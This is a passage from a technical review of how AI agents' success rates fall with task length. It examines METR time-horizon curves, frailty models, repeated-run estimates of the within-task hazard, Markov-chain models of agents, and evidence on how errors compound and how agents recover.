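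|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 50% | 1.05 |
| 1 hour | 90% | 14% | 52% | 87% | 0.35 |
| 2 hours | 82% | 2% | 42% | 98% | 0.14 |
| 4 hours | 67% | 0.03% | 34% | over 99.9% | 0.10 |

The last column shows the hazard an analyst would calculate from the overall success rate without knowing there were two kinds of task. This is the average of 0.1 and 2, weighted by each kind's share of the successes. On very short tasks the agent completes nearly everything, so the average is 1.05. At two hours almost all the successes are easy tasks, so the average is 0.14, although no task's hazard has changed.

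This imaginary agent has a T50 of 67 minutes and a T80 of 14 minutes, close to METR's original figures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A Weibull curve through those two horizons would have a κ of 0.73, within the range Hamilton fitted to real agents.

Frank Proschan described the effect in 1963 to explain why the pooled failure records of aircraft air-conditioning systems showed a falling hazard when the records of individual aircraft did not. Demographers found the same effect in death rates. In 1979 James Vaupel, Kenneth Manton and Eric Stallard gave each person a fixed multiplier on a shared hazard and called it frailty. The frailest people die first, so the survivors are more robust as a group, and the population's death rate rises more slowly than any individual's. In *The Deviant Dynamics of Death in Heterogeneous Populations*, Vaupel and Yashin use the term "spurious age dependence" for cases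 where the population's death rate declines even though each individual's is constant.

Vaupel and Missov (2014), in *Unobserved population heterogeneity*, give a formula for the size of the effect. The slope of the population's hazard equals the average slope of the individual hazards minus the variance of the hazards among survivors. In the example above, the individual slopes are zero and the variance starts at 0.90, so the apparent hazard starts falling at 0.90 per hour for each extra hour. A variance can't be negative, so mixing can only lower the slope. If the variance exceeds the average individual slope, the overall hazard falls even when every task's own hazard is rising.

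METR's log-logistic curve is a frailty curve. If frailty has an exponential distribution with a mean of 1, and H(t) is the cumulative hazard of a task of average frailty, then the overall success rate is 1/(1 + H(t)). Setting H(t) = (t/T50)^β gives METR's formula exactly.

### How much tasks of the same length differ

Mixing can explain the falling hazard only if tasks of the same length differ a lot in difficulty, and repeated runs show that they do. Of the tasks near its T50, GPT-5 always solved about a third, never solved about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. If the success rates on the mixed third are spread evenly, two runs of the same task both succeed about 42% of the time, compared with 25% if every task had a 50% chance of success. The correlation between runs is then about 0.7. When Barry tried a fit for METR that allowed for such differences, he fixed the correlation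 at only 0.1.

Nguyen and Fithian saw a similar pattern in all 26 models, whose runs on a given task mostly all succeeded or all failed. They model a task's difficulty from the time it takes a human, plus one offset for the task's family and another for the task itself. They still had to add a correlation between runs, because one difficulty score per task and one ability score per agent do not capture how well a particular agent suits a particular task. Frailty therefore belongs partly to the pairing of agent and task, so a task that GPT-5 never solves may be routine for another agent of similar overall ability.

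The spread in difficulty also affects what an 80% horizon means. In *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, Moss (2026) defines the typical 80% horizon as the task length at which an agent has an 80% chance of succeeding at a task of average difficulty for that length. The marginal 80% horizon instead uses a task drawn at random from those of that length.

To see why the two definitions differ, take a length at which the agent succeeds on an average task 80% of the time, or at odds of 4 to 1. Suppose half the tasks of that length have odds ten times better and half have odds ten times worse. The success rates are then 98% and 29%, which average to 63%. The hard tasks lower the average far more than the easy ones raise it, because success on the easy ones can't exceed 100%. At 50% the two effects cancel, so both definitions give the same T50.

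For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Moss estimated a typical 80% horizon of 21 minutes and a marginal one of 0.8 minutes, while METR's figure was 15 minutes. Moss first described METR's horizons as typical ones that overstated agents' ability at 80% by about a factor of ten. In comments on the post, Thomas Kwa of METR and Barry argued that METR's curve is closer to the marginal definition, because METR fits it to the results of all tasks near each length, including the hard ones. Moss then withdrew the claim that METR's figures were typical, but also doubted that they were marginal.

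Kwa and Barry have the stronger argument. If its shape is right, a curve fitted directly to passes and failures estimates the average success rate at each task length, which is the marginal quantity. Barry's own model also used the marginal definition, and its 80% horizons for recent leading agents were about twice METR's, rather than a tenth of them. He suggested that Moss's estimates were so low because they included tasks for which experts had only guessed the human completion times. Moss's model treats errors in those guesses as real differences in difficulty, which widens the estimated spread of difficulty and shortens the marginal horizon.

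The marginal rate is the one to use when the forecaster knows only the length of a new task. A single result on that task changes the forecast considerably. In the two-group example, the agent succeeds on 52% of one-hour tasks, but after it succeeds once on a task, its chance of succeeding on that task again is 80%, because the task is probably an easy one.

### Which hazards fit the same success curve

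Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, works out how much a success curve can reveal about the hazard within a task. In Zhao's model, an agent completes a task of human time t and frailty Z with probability

p = exp(−Z × (t/s)^k),

where k is the within-task shape. The hazard inside a task rises if k is above 1, stays constant if k equals 1 and falls if k is below 1. The success curve S(t) is the average of p over all the frailties. Zhao proves that a log-logistic curve with slope β is compatible with every k greater than or equal to β, and with no smaller value. For a Weibull curve the lower limit is κ.

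The lower limit on k comes from short tasks. When t is small, a task's chance of failure is about Z × (t/s)^k, so the average chance of failure shrinks no faster than t^k as tasks get shorter. On METR's curve it shrinks as t^β. So k must be at least β, because a smaller k would produce more failures on very short tasks than the curve shows.

k has no upper limit, because a wider spread of frailty can offset a steeper hazard within tasks. For every k above β, some distribution of frailty reproduces the curve exactly, so no amount of single-run data could show which k is correct. This distribution has such a long tail that its mean is infinite, which in practice means that the agent almost always fails some tasks, however short they are.

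The six agents in the earlier table of horizons had slopes between 0.60 and 0.96. A hazard that falls, stays constant or rises within tasks could have produced any of those curves, and any of Hamilton's values of κ. In one of Zhao's simulations, every task had a constant hazard but frailty varied widely, and a Weibull curve fitted to the results had a κ of 0.53.

If the slope were above 1, k would have to be above 1 too, which would mean the hazard rises within tasks. No other slope shows whether the hazard rises or falls, so a curve alone can never give evidence of a falling hazard within tasks.

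### How repeated runs identify k

Economists face a similar problem with unemployment. People who have been out of work for longer are less likely to find a job, either because long unemployment harms their prospects or because the most employable people find jobs first. Following the same people through several spells of unemployment helps separate the two explanations. For agents, Zhao uses repeated runs of the same task.

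Suppose runs of a task are independent once its frailty is fixed. The chance that r runs all succeed is then

p^r = exp(−r × Z × (t/s)^k).

Running the task r times has the same effect as multiplying its cumulative hazard by r. Lengthening the task also multiplies the cumulative hazard, and it does so by r when the length grows by a factor of r^(1/k). Averaging over all the tasks gives

pass^r(t) = S(r^(1/k) × t).

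If each task has a constant hazard, two successes on a one-hour task are as likely as one success on a two-hour task. In the two-group example, two runs of the same one-hour task both succeed with probability ½ exp(−0.2) + ½ exp(−4) = 0.42, which equals S(2h). Treating all runs as independent, as if tasks did not differ, would give 0.52² = 0.27.

The next table shows how repeated runs can distinguish between hazards that produce the same success curve. It uses the agent from the previous section, with a T50 of eight hours and a β of 0.8. In every row, a single run on an eight-hour task succeeds half the time.

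| Hazard within tasks | Chance that two runs of an eight-hour task both succeed | Length at which both succeed half the time |
|---|---|---|
| Falling, k = 0.8 | 33% | 3.4 hours |
| Constant, k = 1 | 36% | 4 hours |
| Rising, k = 2 | 43% | 5.7 hours |
| Every task always or never solved | 50% | 8 hours |

The more that runs of the same task agree, the higher k must be. Agreement means that tasks differ widely in frailty, and these differences flatten the overall success curve. For that curve to be as steep as the one METR observes, success on tasks of equal frailty must fall steeply with length.

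METR's published horizons for GPT-5 imply a β of about 0.8. A constant hazard within tasks would then mean that two runs at T50 both succeed about 36% of the time. The figure from METR's description is 42%, which implies a k of about 1.8. This estimate is rough because METR gives the shares of tasks in round fractions and the tasks range from 90 minutes to three hours.

Success rates can show whether the average hazard rises with task length, without the Weibull formula. Two runs of a one-hour task have twice the cumulative hazard of one run. If the average hazard never rises with length, a two-hour task has at most that much cumulative hazard, so a single run of it should succeed at least as often as two one-hour runs both succeed. If the two one-hour runs both succeed more often, the average hazard must rise at some length.

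### What Zhao found in METR's runs

Zhao applied this method to METR's two public releases of individual runs. The first has 170 tasks and about 41,600 runs, and the second has 228 tasks and about 24,000 runs. They share 155 tasks, so the second is not an independent replication. Zhao kept agents with at least two runs on each of at least 60 tasks, which left 33 agents in the first release and 20 in the second.

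The estimate takes two steps. The first fits a log-logistic curve to each agent's single-run success rates. The second calculates, for each task, the share of pairs of runs in which both succeeded, then finds how far the curve must shift to match those shares. For example, an agent that succeeds in four of six runs has 15 pairs of runs, and both runs succeed in six of them, or 40%. Squaring the success rate would give 44%, which is too high because it also pairs each run with itself. Measured in doublings of task length, the shift equals 1/k, so values below 1 indicate a rising hazard. Zhao obtained 95% intervals by resampling whole families of tasks.

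None of the 626 usable combinations of agent and analysis choices gave an interval entirely above 1, so the repeated runs give no evidence that the hazard falls within tasks. The combinations reuse the same tasks and runs, so they amount to far fewer than 626 separate tests, and many of the intervals include 1.

The estimates suggest a rising hazard for the strongest agents, which Zhao defines as those with a T50 of at least 100 minutes. With all pairs of runs, the interval was entirely below 1 for all five such agents in the first release and nine of ten in the second. The table gives a stricter version that uses only pairs from batches that METR started at different times.

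| Release | Agent | 1/k (95% interval) | k at the central estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | o4-mini | 0.38 (0.20–0.76) | 2.7 |
| First | o3 | 0.39 (0.17–0.76) | 2.6 |
| First | GPT-5 | 0.30 (0.12–0.54) | 3.3 |
| First | Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.43 (0.16–0.79) | 2.3 |
| First | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 0.24 (0.03–0.61) | 4.1 |
| Second | Claude Opus 4 | 0.67 (0.37–1.19) | 1.5 |
| Second | o3 | 0.46 (0.21–0.88) | 2.2 |
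| Second | GPT-5 | 0.45 (0.23–0.82) | 2.2 |
| Second | GPT-5.3-Codex | 0.52 (0.27–0.97) | 1.9 |
| Second | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.57 (0.28–1.05) | 1.8 |

All five intervals are below 1 in the first release, and three of the five are below 1 in the second. The other five strong agents in the second release had too few tasks with runs in separate batches.

Zhao also cites Alfredo Merlet Echavarría's separate analysis of the same runs. On average across agents, T50 was 2.3 to 2.4 times the task length at which four runs have a 50% chance of all succeeding. With a constant hazard within tasks, it would be four times that length, so the result again implies a k above 1, about 1.6.

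The success curve alone supports the same conclusion for o3 and GPT-5 in the first release, with slopes of 1.07 and 1.11. But in the second release their slopes are 0.90 and 0.79, so the evidence from the success curve depends on which tasks METR included.

### The effect of how METR obtained human times

The result for the second release depends on where the human times came from. When Zhao kept only the tasks that people had completed under timed conditions, the interval was entirely below 1 for three of the five strong agents in the first release and none of the ten in the second. Six strong agents in the second release had enough data on tasks with only an expert's time estimate, and none of their intervals was entirely below 1.

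Smaller samples widen the intervals, which could explain some of this, but the central estimates also changed. In the second release, the median 1/k across agents was 0.66 with all tasks, 0.78 with timed tasks and 0.98 with estimated ones. The last figure covers only 13 of the 20 agents, so the three are not strictly comparable. Still, the median is lower for all tasks than for either group alone, which suggests that combining the groups may itself lower 1/k.

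Estimated times are much more common among the longest tasks. If tasks with estimated times are harder or easier for agents than timed tasks of the same listed length, the changing mix would distort the comparison between short and long tasks. Zhao lists this and errors in the human times as possible explanations but has not established either.

The effect of errors in human times would depend on the kind of error. If measured times scatter randomly around a task's true length, as repeated measurements do, the method overestimates 1/k and understates the rise in the hazard. If true lengths instead scatter around the recorded time, as they might when an expert assigns "four hours" to a range of jobs, 1/k is unaffected. Zhao used Barry's estimates of the noise to extrapolate to perfectly measured times, and found that the median 1/k for strong agents fell from 0.52 to 0.43 in the second release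 and from 0.39 to 0.34 in the first. This correction is right for the first kind of error but too large for the second.

### The assumptions behind k

The estimates of k depend on several other assumptions, most of which cannot be tested with METR's data. The table shows the effect of violating each one, with examples Zhao calculated for artificial data.

| Assumption | What happens if it is false |
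|---|---|
| Runs of a task are independent once its success probability is fixed | Positive correlation makes k too high. A correlation of 0.1 turned a true k of 2 into 2.7. |
| The spread of difficulty is the same at every length | The shift between the curves no longer has to equal 1/k. |
| Crashes, reruns and the number of runs do not depend on difficulty in a way that changes with length | k can be wrong. In two examples, a true k of 1 became 0.87 and 0.58. |
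| The mix of task sources stays the same at every length, or all sources have the same success curve | k can be wrong in either direction. In two examples, a true k of 2 became 1.4 and 3.1. |
| The single-run success curve is log-logistic | k can be wrong by an amount that has no known general limit. |
| The hazard has a Weibull form within tasks | The value of k loses its meaning, but the test of direction still works. |
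| The prefix assumption | k does not describe how the hazard changes during a task. |

Correlated runs are the most obvious danger, because they would make the hazard falsely appear to rise. Runs started together might share a faulty server, or the model might produce nearly identical output each time. Zhao compared pairs from the same batch with pairs from different batches and found no clear extra agreement within batches. The comparison is weak, however, because in simulations with a true excess correlation of 0.1, it detected the correlation only 5–13% of the time.

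A correlation that small would not overturn the results for the strong agents. Their estimates of k would fall to 1 only if the correlation between runs, beyond the agreement that differences in difficulty produce, were at least 0.57 in the first release and 0.26 in the second. Using separate batches removes correlation that arises within a batch, but not correlation from a cause that affects every batch, such as a tool that is always broken for one agent.

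Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty plateaus between 2 and 30 minutes. This casts some doubt on the assumed log-logistic curve, though the plateau matters less for the strong agents. Their model also lets the spread of difficulty change with task length, while Zhao's requires it to stay constant.

Zhao also checked the model with sets of three runs. If the model is right, the chance that three runs all succeed should imply the same k as the chance that two do. The two estimates differed significantly for three of 31 agents in the first release and five of 20 in the second, but only one of those eight was a strong agent. So the model seems to fit the agents with the clearest evidence of a high k reasonably well.

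### Two readings of a k above 1

Under the prefix assumption, a k above 1 means an agent becomes more likely to fail as it gets further into a task. This might happen because errors compound, for example when a mistake in an early file causes more mistakes in later ones. With a k of 2, doubling the length of a task quadruples its cumulative hazard. An agent with a 90% chance of completing a one-hour task would have a 66% chance on a two-hour task of the same frailty, compared with 81% under a constant hazard.

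Without the prefix assumption, k describes only how difficulty varies between tasks of different lengths. A k of 2 would then mean that a task's difficulty for the agent grows with the square of the time a person needs. A four-hour task might demand a harder idea than a two-hour task, and the agent might be more likely to fail from its first action onward. The risk of failure could still stay constant, or even fall, during each run.

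Very high values of k fit the second reading well. As k increases, the model approaches the case where the agent either always solves a given task or never does. If GPT-5 failed a task because it lacked a necessary skill, it would fail every repeat too, and the estimated k would be high even if no errors had built up during the run. GPT-5's k of 3.3 in the first release could therefore reflect a sharp limit on which tasks it can do.

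Under both readings, a forecaster should expect less benefit from a general improvement in reliability. In Zhao's model, halving the hazard on every task multiplies every horizon by 2^(1/k). With GPT-5's k of 2.2 from the second release, that factor is about 1.4, compared with 3.2 if a κ of 0.6 describes the agent's own hazard.

METR's data can't show which reading is correct, because each task appears at only one length. Zhao proposes running an agent repeatedly on longer and longer portions of the same task. Researchers could also insert errors at chosen points and measure whether the agent recovers or makes more errors, which would separate the effect of the agent's own mistakes from the difficulty of the task.

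## Are the steps of a task independent, and does the error rate per step stay constant?

METR's pass-or-fail results do not show where in a run an agent went wrong. Other researchers have recorded errors at each step, mostly on artificial tasks in which a longer task is a shorter one continued. Some have planted errors in a model's history to see what it does next. The baseline for these experiments is again a chain of independent steps, in which an agent that gets each step right with probability r completes n steps without an error with probability r^n.

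### Success over n steps, with and without repair

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the formula r^n around to find the number of steps at which success falls to a given rate s:

n = ln(s)/ln(r).

An agent with 99% accuracy per step has a 50% chance of completing a 69-step task, and one with 99.9% accuracy has the same chance at 693 steps. A gain of less than one percentage point in per-step accuracy can therefore make the tasks an agent completes ten times longer, which is why Sinha and colleagues argue that short benchmarks understate progress.

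The formula treats every error as fatal, but agents can repair some of them. If an agent repairs a share c of its errors before they do lasting damage, the chance of a fatal error at each step is (1 − r)(1 − c), and

success = [1 − (1 − r)(1 − c)]^n.

The table uses an error rate of 1% per step.

| Share of errors repaired | Fatal errors per step | Success over 100 steps | Success over 1,000 steps |
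|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 50% | 0.5% | 61% | 0.7% |
| 90% | 0.1% | 90% | 37% |
| 99% | 0.01% | 99% | 90% |

An agent that repairs nine in ten of its errors fails as often as one that makes a tenth as many and repairs none. Its chance of failing at each step (the hazard) stays constant, so its success rate still falls exponentially with task length, but more slowly than without repairs. Ord took a constant hazard as a sign that agents recover poorly from mistakes, but an agent that repairs a fixed share of its errors would have one too, even if that share were large.

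If errors cluster, r^n underestimates the chance of an error-free run even when the average error rate is correct, because the errors are concentrated in fewer runs. An agent that errs on 10% of steps gets two steps right 81% of the time if its errors are independent, but 90% of the time if they always come in pairs. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) derives a general version of this result and reports a small positive correlation between step errors in one of four conditions, reasoning chains that share a context. In its data on games, multiplying the success rates of the steps underestimated the share of error-free runs at every length beyond a few steps.

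### Agents as absorbing Markov chains

A Markov chain extends the calculation to agents that go off track and recover. At each step the agent is in one of several states, and its chance of moving to any other state depends only on its current state. The chain is absorbing if it contains states the agent cannot leave, which here are success and failure. The table describes an invented agent.

| Current state | On track next | Off track next | Success | Failure |
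|---|---|---|---|---|
| On track | 93% | 2% | 5% | 0% |
| Off track | 30% | 60% | 0% | 10% |

Let Q be the matrix of moves between the two unfinished states, and let R₊ be the column of exits to success. The matrix Q^t gives the chance of being in each unfinished state after t steps. Adding up the exits to success at every step gives the chance of succeeding within d steps:

R(d) = (I + Q + Q² + … + Q^(d−1)) R₊ = (I − Q^d)(I − Q)^(−1) R₊,

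where I is the identity matrix and R(d) has one entry for each starting state. As d grows, Q^d shrinks to zero. The remaining matrix, (I − Q)^(−1), holds the average number of steps the agent spends in each state before it finishes. This agent spends an average of 18.2 steps on track, with a 5% chance of success at each, so it eventually succeeds 91% of the time. If its chance of getting back on track at each step were 10% instead of 30%, with the difference added to its chance of staying off track, it would succeed 83% of the time.

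With only one unfinished state, the formula needs no matrices. If the agent succeeds with probability μ at each step and fails with probability ε, then

R(d) = μ/(μ + ε) × (1 − (1 − μ − ε)^d).

At μ = 5% and ε = 1%, the agent succeeds within 20 steps 59% of the time and eventually succeeds 83% of the time. When failures are rare, this formula has the same form as the Goel–Okumoto model, a standard model of reliability growth.

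R(d) rises with d because d is the number of steps the agent may take, while the success curve S(t) falls with task length. In the one-state chain, longer tasks have a lower μ. A task that would take n steps on average if nothing went wrong has μ = 1/n, so the agent eventually succeeds with probability 1/(1 + nε). This is METR's log-logistic curve with a slope of 1. It is flatter than an exponential because the number of steps varies between runs, even though the hazard at each step is constant.

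*Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) introduces TraceToChain, a program that fits an absorbing chain to records of agents' runs. It groups similar steps into states such as "plan", "tool call" or "retry", then estimates the probabilities by counting moves between them. Two tests then decide whether to accept the chain:

- The memory test checks whether the previous state helps to predict the next one once the current state is known. It uses the Akaike information criterion, which penalises extra parameters, to compare a chain with one step of memory against a chain with two.
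- The timing test compares how many steps successful runs took with the number the chain predicts, using a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. A mismatch could mean that the agent's rates change along the run.

In simulations, both tests accepted all 30 sets of runs that came from a true one-step chain. The memory test rejected all 15 sets with longer memory, but the timing test accepted them all. A chain that predicts success times well may therefore still be wrong about independence. None of the simulated sets had rates that drifted during a run, so it is unknown whether the timing test can detect drift. The timing test also uses only successful runs, so it is poorly suited to detecting a rising risk of failure.

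The memory test can also reject a chain because some tasks are harder than others. A recent error is a sign that the current task is hard, so it helps predict the next error even if no step affects another.

As a final check, TraceToChain fitted chains to half the runs in each of seven artificial sets and predicted the success rates of the other half. Its predictions were within 5.3 percentage points at every number of steps. These runs again came from true absorbing chains, so the result shows that the program can recover a chain that exists, but not whether real agents behave like one. The public records that might have been used to test this lack the necessary detail about each step.

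### Errors after errors

Sinha and colleagues tested independence directly. They gave models a list of common five-letter words, each paired with a whole number from −99 to 99. On each turn the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task requires no planning or outside knowledge. All but the two smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn, but even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns more than half the time.

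Accuracy on single turns also fell as the run went on. The researchers counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong, so earlier errors did not automatically make later turns count as wrong.

To find the cause, the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones, controlled what share were wrong, and measured accuracy on turn 100. Even when every earlier answer was right, accuracy was lower than at the start, apparently because the text was longer. Wrong answers lowered it further, an effect they call self-conditioning. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect on turn 100 after a correct history, but errors in the history still made them less accurate. Because the researchers set the share of errors themselves, differences in difficulty between runs can't explain the effect of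 those errors.

Reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, did not show the effect. The accuracy of Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on stayed stable even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may have trained these models to get the task right instead of continuing the pattern of the text, or that not seeing their reasoning from earlier turns may help. Prompting other models to reason step by step did not remove the effect, but showing them only the most recent turns reduced it.

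Reasoning also allowed models to do far more in a single turn. When Sinha and colleagues asked models to add up the values of many words at once, GPT-5 handled 2,176 words with at least 80% accuracy, compared with 432 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. If GPT-5's errors were independent and any one of them made the total wrong, it would have made about one error in every 9,800 additions.

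These models date from 2025, and adding numbers from a list is much simpler than an agent's usual work. The researchers looked for the same pattern in realistic tasks by reading descriptions of failed runs from three agent benchmarks. They judged that about 20% of failures on GAIA (questions for a general assistant), 33% on WebShop (online shopping) and 48% on ALFWorld (household tasks in a text-based simulation) resembled self-conditioning. Many of these agents repeated an action that had already failed. But no one had inserted the errors deliberately, so these runs can't show that early mistakes caused the later ones.

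Self-conditioning only starts once an agent has made an error. If any single error ruins a task, success depends only on how often the agent errs when it has made no earlier errors, so self-conditioning doesn't affect the success rate. Self-conditioning matters when the agent could have repaired its first error but goes on to make more.

### A geometric law with falling step accuracy

*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) tested nine models on four kinds of artificial task with 2 to 32 dependent steps, in 10,664 runs. In three kinds, the model receives a series of instructions, such as changes to account balances. In the fourth, it must follow a hidden chain of nodes, using a tool to inspect each node to find the next one. For each of the 36 combinations of model and task, Mittal compared three descriptions of how the success rate falls as the number of steps grows: a geometric curve (r^n),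 a straight line and a sudden threshold. The geometric curve fit best in 28 of them.

That makes it the best of the three shapes Mittal tested, and the other two are extreme. Mittal did not test a Weibull curve, so the analysis could have missed a moderately rising or falling hazard.

Mittal also reports that the hazard rises within a run, citing a drop in average step accuracy from 0.58 in the first third of long runs to 0.44 in the last third. But that average seems to include steps taken after an agent has failed, while a hazard counts only the first failure. Even if the hazard is constant, step accuracy will fall as more runs go wrong and stay wrong.

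The drop is smaller than that explanation alone would predict. If every run had the same constant hazard and no agent ever recovered, an accuracy of 0.58 in the first third would fall to about 0.05 in the last. The averages probably combine models that nearly always succeed with models that nearly always fail, so they can't show whether the hazard rises.

The hidden-chain task provides better evidence. The first eight moves of a sixteen-move chain are the same kind of work as an eight-move chain, so the prefix assumption is roughly true by design. If the hazard is constant, doubling the length should square the success rate. The table shows this for the three models that did best at eight moves.

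| Model | Success at 8 moves | Prediction for 16 moves | Success at 16 moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 87% | 76% | 13% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 67% | 45% | 27% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 67% | 45% | 0% |

All three did worse than predicted, so their hazard seems to have risen along the chain. Zhao also found a rising hazard for the strongest agents in METR's data, but could not tell whether risk grew within each run or longer tasks were harder. On this task, the hazard does seem to rise within the run. The evidence is limited, since every success rate is a multiple of one fifteenth, which suggests about 15 runs for each figure. Mittal's three commercial models (GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Claude 3 Haiku) are also small, and developers have long since replaced them.

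Mittal also tested whether long text causes the decline by giving the models a shortened history. Success then fell faster with length. Mittal suggests that the shortened history removed reasoning the models still depended on. Sinha and colleagues found the opposite when they hid older turns, but in their task the latest total contains everything the model needs. Trimming an agent's history can therefore remove old errors or information it needs, and which effect is larger depends on the task.

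### Averages over unequal models and tasks

Mittal uses an average step reliability of r = 0.61 to predict success rates on tasks as long as those in popular benchmarks, and reports 0.42 for eight steps and 0.24 for a hundred. These numbers do not follow from the formula, since 0.61^8 is about 0.02 and 0.61^100 is effectively zero.

The predictions make more sense as averages of separate predictions for each combination of model and task. Suppose a quarter of the combinations have a step reliability of 99.95%, a fifth have 97% and the rest have 30%. Their average step reliability is 61%, but their average success rate is 41% at eight steps and 25% at a hundred, close to Mittal's figures. Nearly all the successes at a hundred steps come from the most reliable quarter. For the average success rate to be 24% at a hundred steps, at least one combination must have a step reliability above 98.5%,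 which is hard to reconcile with Mittal's claim that reliability levels off well below 100% even for the strongest models.

The same problem affects the conclusion Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) draw from a much larger experiment in *Beyond pass@1*. They ran ten open models on 396 tasks in software engineering, web research and document processing, totaling 23,392 runs under two agent designs. They sorted the tasks by how long a person would need, from under five minutes ("short") to over two hours ("very long"). With the standard agent design, the average success rate was 76.3% on short tasks, 59.8% on medium, 50.5% on long and 52.1% on very long.

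Khanal and colleagues conclude that success falls faster with task length than it would if the error rate were constant. They treat long tasks as four times the length of short ones, so they predict long-task success by raising the short-task success rate to the fourth power. They highlight Qwen3 30B, which succeeded on 22% of long tasks against a prediction of 33%. But the averages contradict their conclusion. The average success rate on short tasks was 76.3%, which gives a prediction of 34% for long tasks, and the observed rate was 50.5%. The table applies their method to every model.

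| Model | Success on short tasks | Prediction for long tasks | Success on long tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5 Air | 95% | 81% | 79% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 94% | 78% | 79% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 94% | 78% | 82% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 93% | 74% | 85% |
| Qwen3 32B | 81% | 43% | 44% |
| Qwen3 30B | 76% | 33% | 22% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 75% | 31% | 37% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 74% | 30% | 63% |
| Mistral Nemo | 54% | 8% | 12% |
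| Llama 3.1 8B | 25% | 0.4% | 2% |

Eight of the ten models did better than the prediction for that model. The ten predictions average 46%, so differences between the models explain about 12 of the 16 or 17 points between 34% and 50.5%. Differences between tasks could explain the rest. For example, a model that succeeds every time on half of its short tasks and 50% of the time on the other half has an average success rate of 75%. The fourth power of 75% is 32%, but if both kinds of task became four times as long, the model would succeed 53% of the time overall.

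The prediction also depends heavily on how much longer the long tasks are assumed to be. Short tasks take a person at most five minutes and long ones at least thirty, so the true ratio is at least six. Using six would lower every prediction and make the models look even better by comparison. Even Qwen3 30B's shortfall might be noise, because its success rate on short tasks could be as low as 67%, which would make the prediction for long tasks 20% (0.67^4).

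On medium tasks, which the researchers treat as twice the length of short ones, six of the ten models fell below their predicted success rate, though GLM-4.5 Air missed it by less than a percentage point. Mistral Nemo had the largest shortfall, succeeding on 12% of medium tasks against a predicted 29%. But its success rate stayed at 12% on long tasks and fell only to 8% on very long ones. If the error rate rose with task length, the success rate would instead fall slowly at first and faster later.

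Human time may also be a poor measure of how much work an agent must do on these tasks. Some document tasks that take a person 45 to 60 minutes need only four to eight tool calls, while software tasks of the same length need 15 to 25. Average partial credit fell from 0.90 to 0.44 between short and very long software tasks, but only from 0.74 to 0.71 on document tasks.

Khanal and colleagues consider some declines in success too steep for independent errors, and attribute them to positive correlation between errors. But for a given average error rate, positive correlation makes error-free runs more common, so it can't explain a success rate lower than independent errors would predict. A rate that low would require the error rate to rise during a task, or longer tasks to be harder at every step.

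One of their observations suggests that longer tasks are harder from the start. GLM-4.5 Air stopped before completing the first part of the task in 1% of its short runs and 25% of its very long ones. This may be partly because every task has between three and six parts, so the first part of a long task is itself longer. In either case, the prefix assumption requires the start of a very long task to resemble a short task, and it does not.

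### Different hazards for different kinds of error

A single step can require several abilities, and they may fail at different rates. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) tested Qwen3-8B with reasoning switched off, giving it a ledger of 400 records one at a time. For each record, the model had to write a running count, add two numbers and say whether it had seen the record's code before. Serval scored the three answers separately, in 20 runs on each of two computers.

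On the first computer, the rate of first errors in recognising repeated codes rose from 0.19% per step before step 200 to 1.1% afterwards. Errors in processing the current record stayed roughly level, between 0.37% and 0.49% per step. The running count was correct at all 8,000 steps. The second computer gave similar results.

The rate of recognition errors rose at least partly because the model had more to remember as the ledger grew, so the rise doesn't show that the model got worse at the same task. It missed repeats of codes from 5 or 40 steps earlier about as often in the first half (7 of 120) as in the second (4 of 100). It missed more of the repeats from 150 and 300 steps earlier, which could only occur late in the run. It also reported new codes as repeats once in the first half and 39 times in the second. A long project might also give an agent more to remember as it goes on.

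The model counted without error when left undisturbed, but it did not recover from an error on its own. When Serval raised the count in the model's history by ten, the model continued from the wrong number in all 20 runs and had not corrected it 20 steps later. When each later message included the correct count, the model returned to it within two steps. Inserting irrelevant text before each record also made the model fail in every run. An error rate measured under one set of conditions can therefore give a very misleading forecast for another. All these results come from one small model, and Sinha and colleagues' results suggest that a reasoning model would do better.

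Models also differ in when they fail. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung, 2026) adapted the marshmallow test, in which a child can take one treat now or wait and get two. At each of 20 steps, a model could wait or take the smaller reward, which ended the run. The model waited to the end in 82% of the 84,540 records, and the rest give the step at which it took the reward. These are lifetime data, like those engineers collect in life tests.

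Across all runs, 6.2% ended at the first step, and the hazard then averaged about 0.7% per step. This pattern came from combining models with different hazards. GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku had a nearly flat hazard, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite failed mostly at the start, and Llama 3.1 8B had one peak early and another late. Telling a model to act as a child rather than an adult also multiplied its odds of taking the reward by almost nine. Taking the reward is a choice rather than a mistake in the work, so these hazards are weak evidence of how agents fail at coding, but they do show that the shape of the hazard can differ between models on the same task.

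### When agents recover from a mistake

*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on recovery in realistic work. It covers 2,518 agent runs on software engineering, terminal use and biological data analysis, using several generations of models, including some from the Claude, GPT-5 and Gemini families. Two people marked the first mistake in each run, and the software and terminal runs also had a label for every step.

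In software engineering, agents got 3.0% of steps wrong after a correct step and 40.4% after a wrong one. In computer use, the figures were 5.3% and 58.1%. If steps were independent and all runs had the same error rate, the two figures for each kind of work would be equal.

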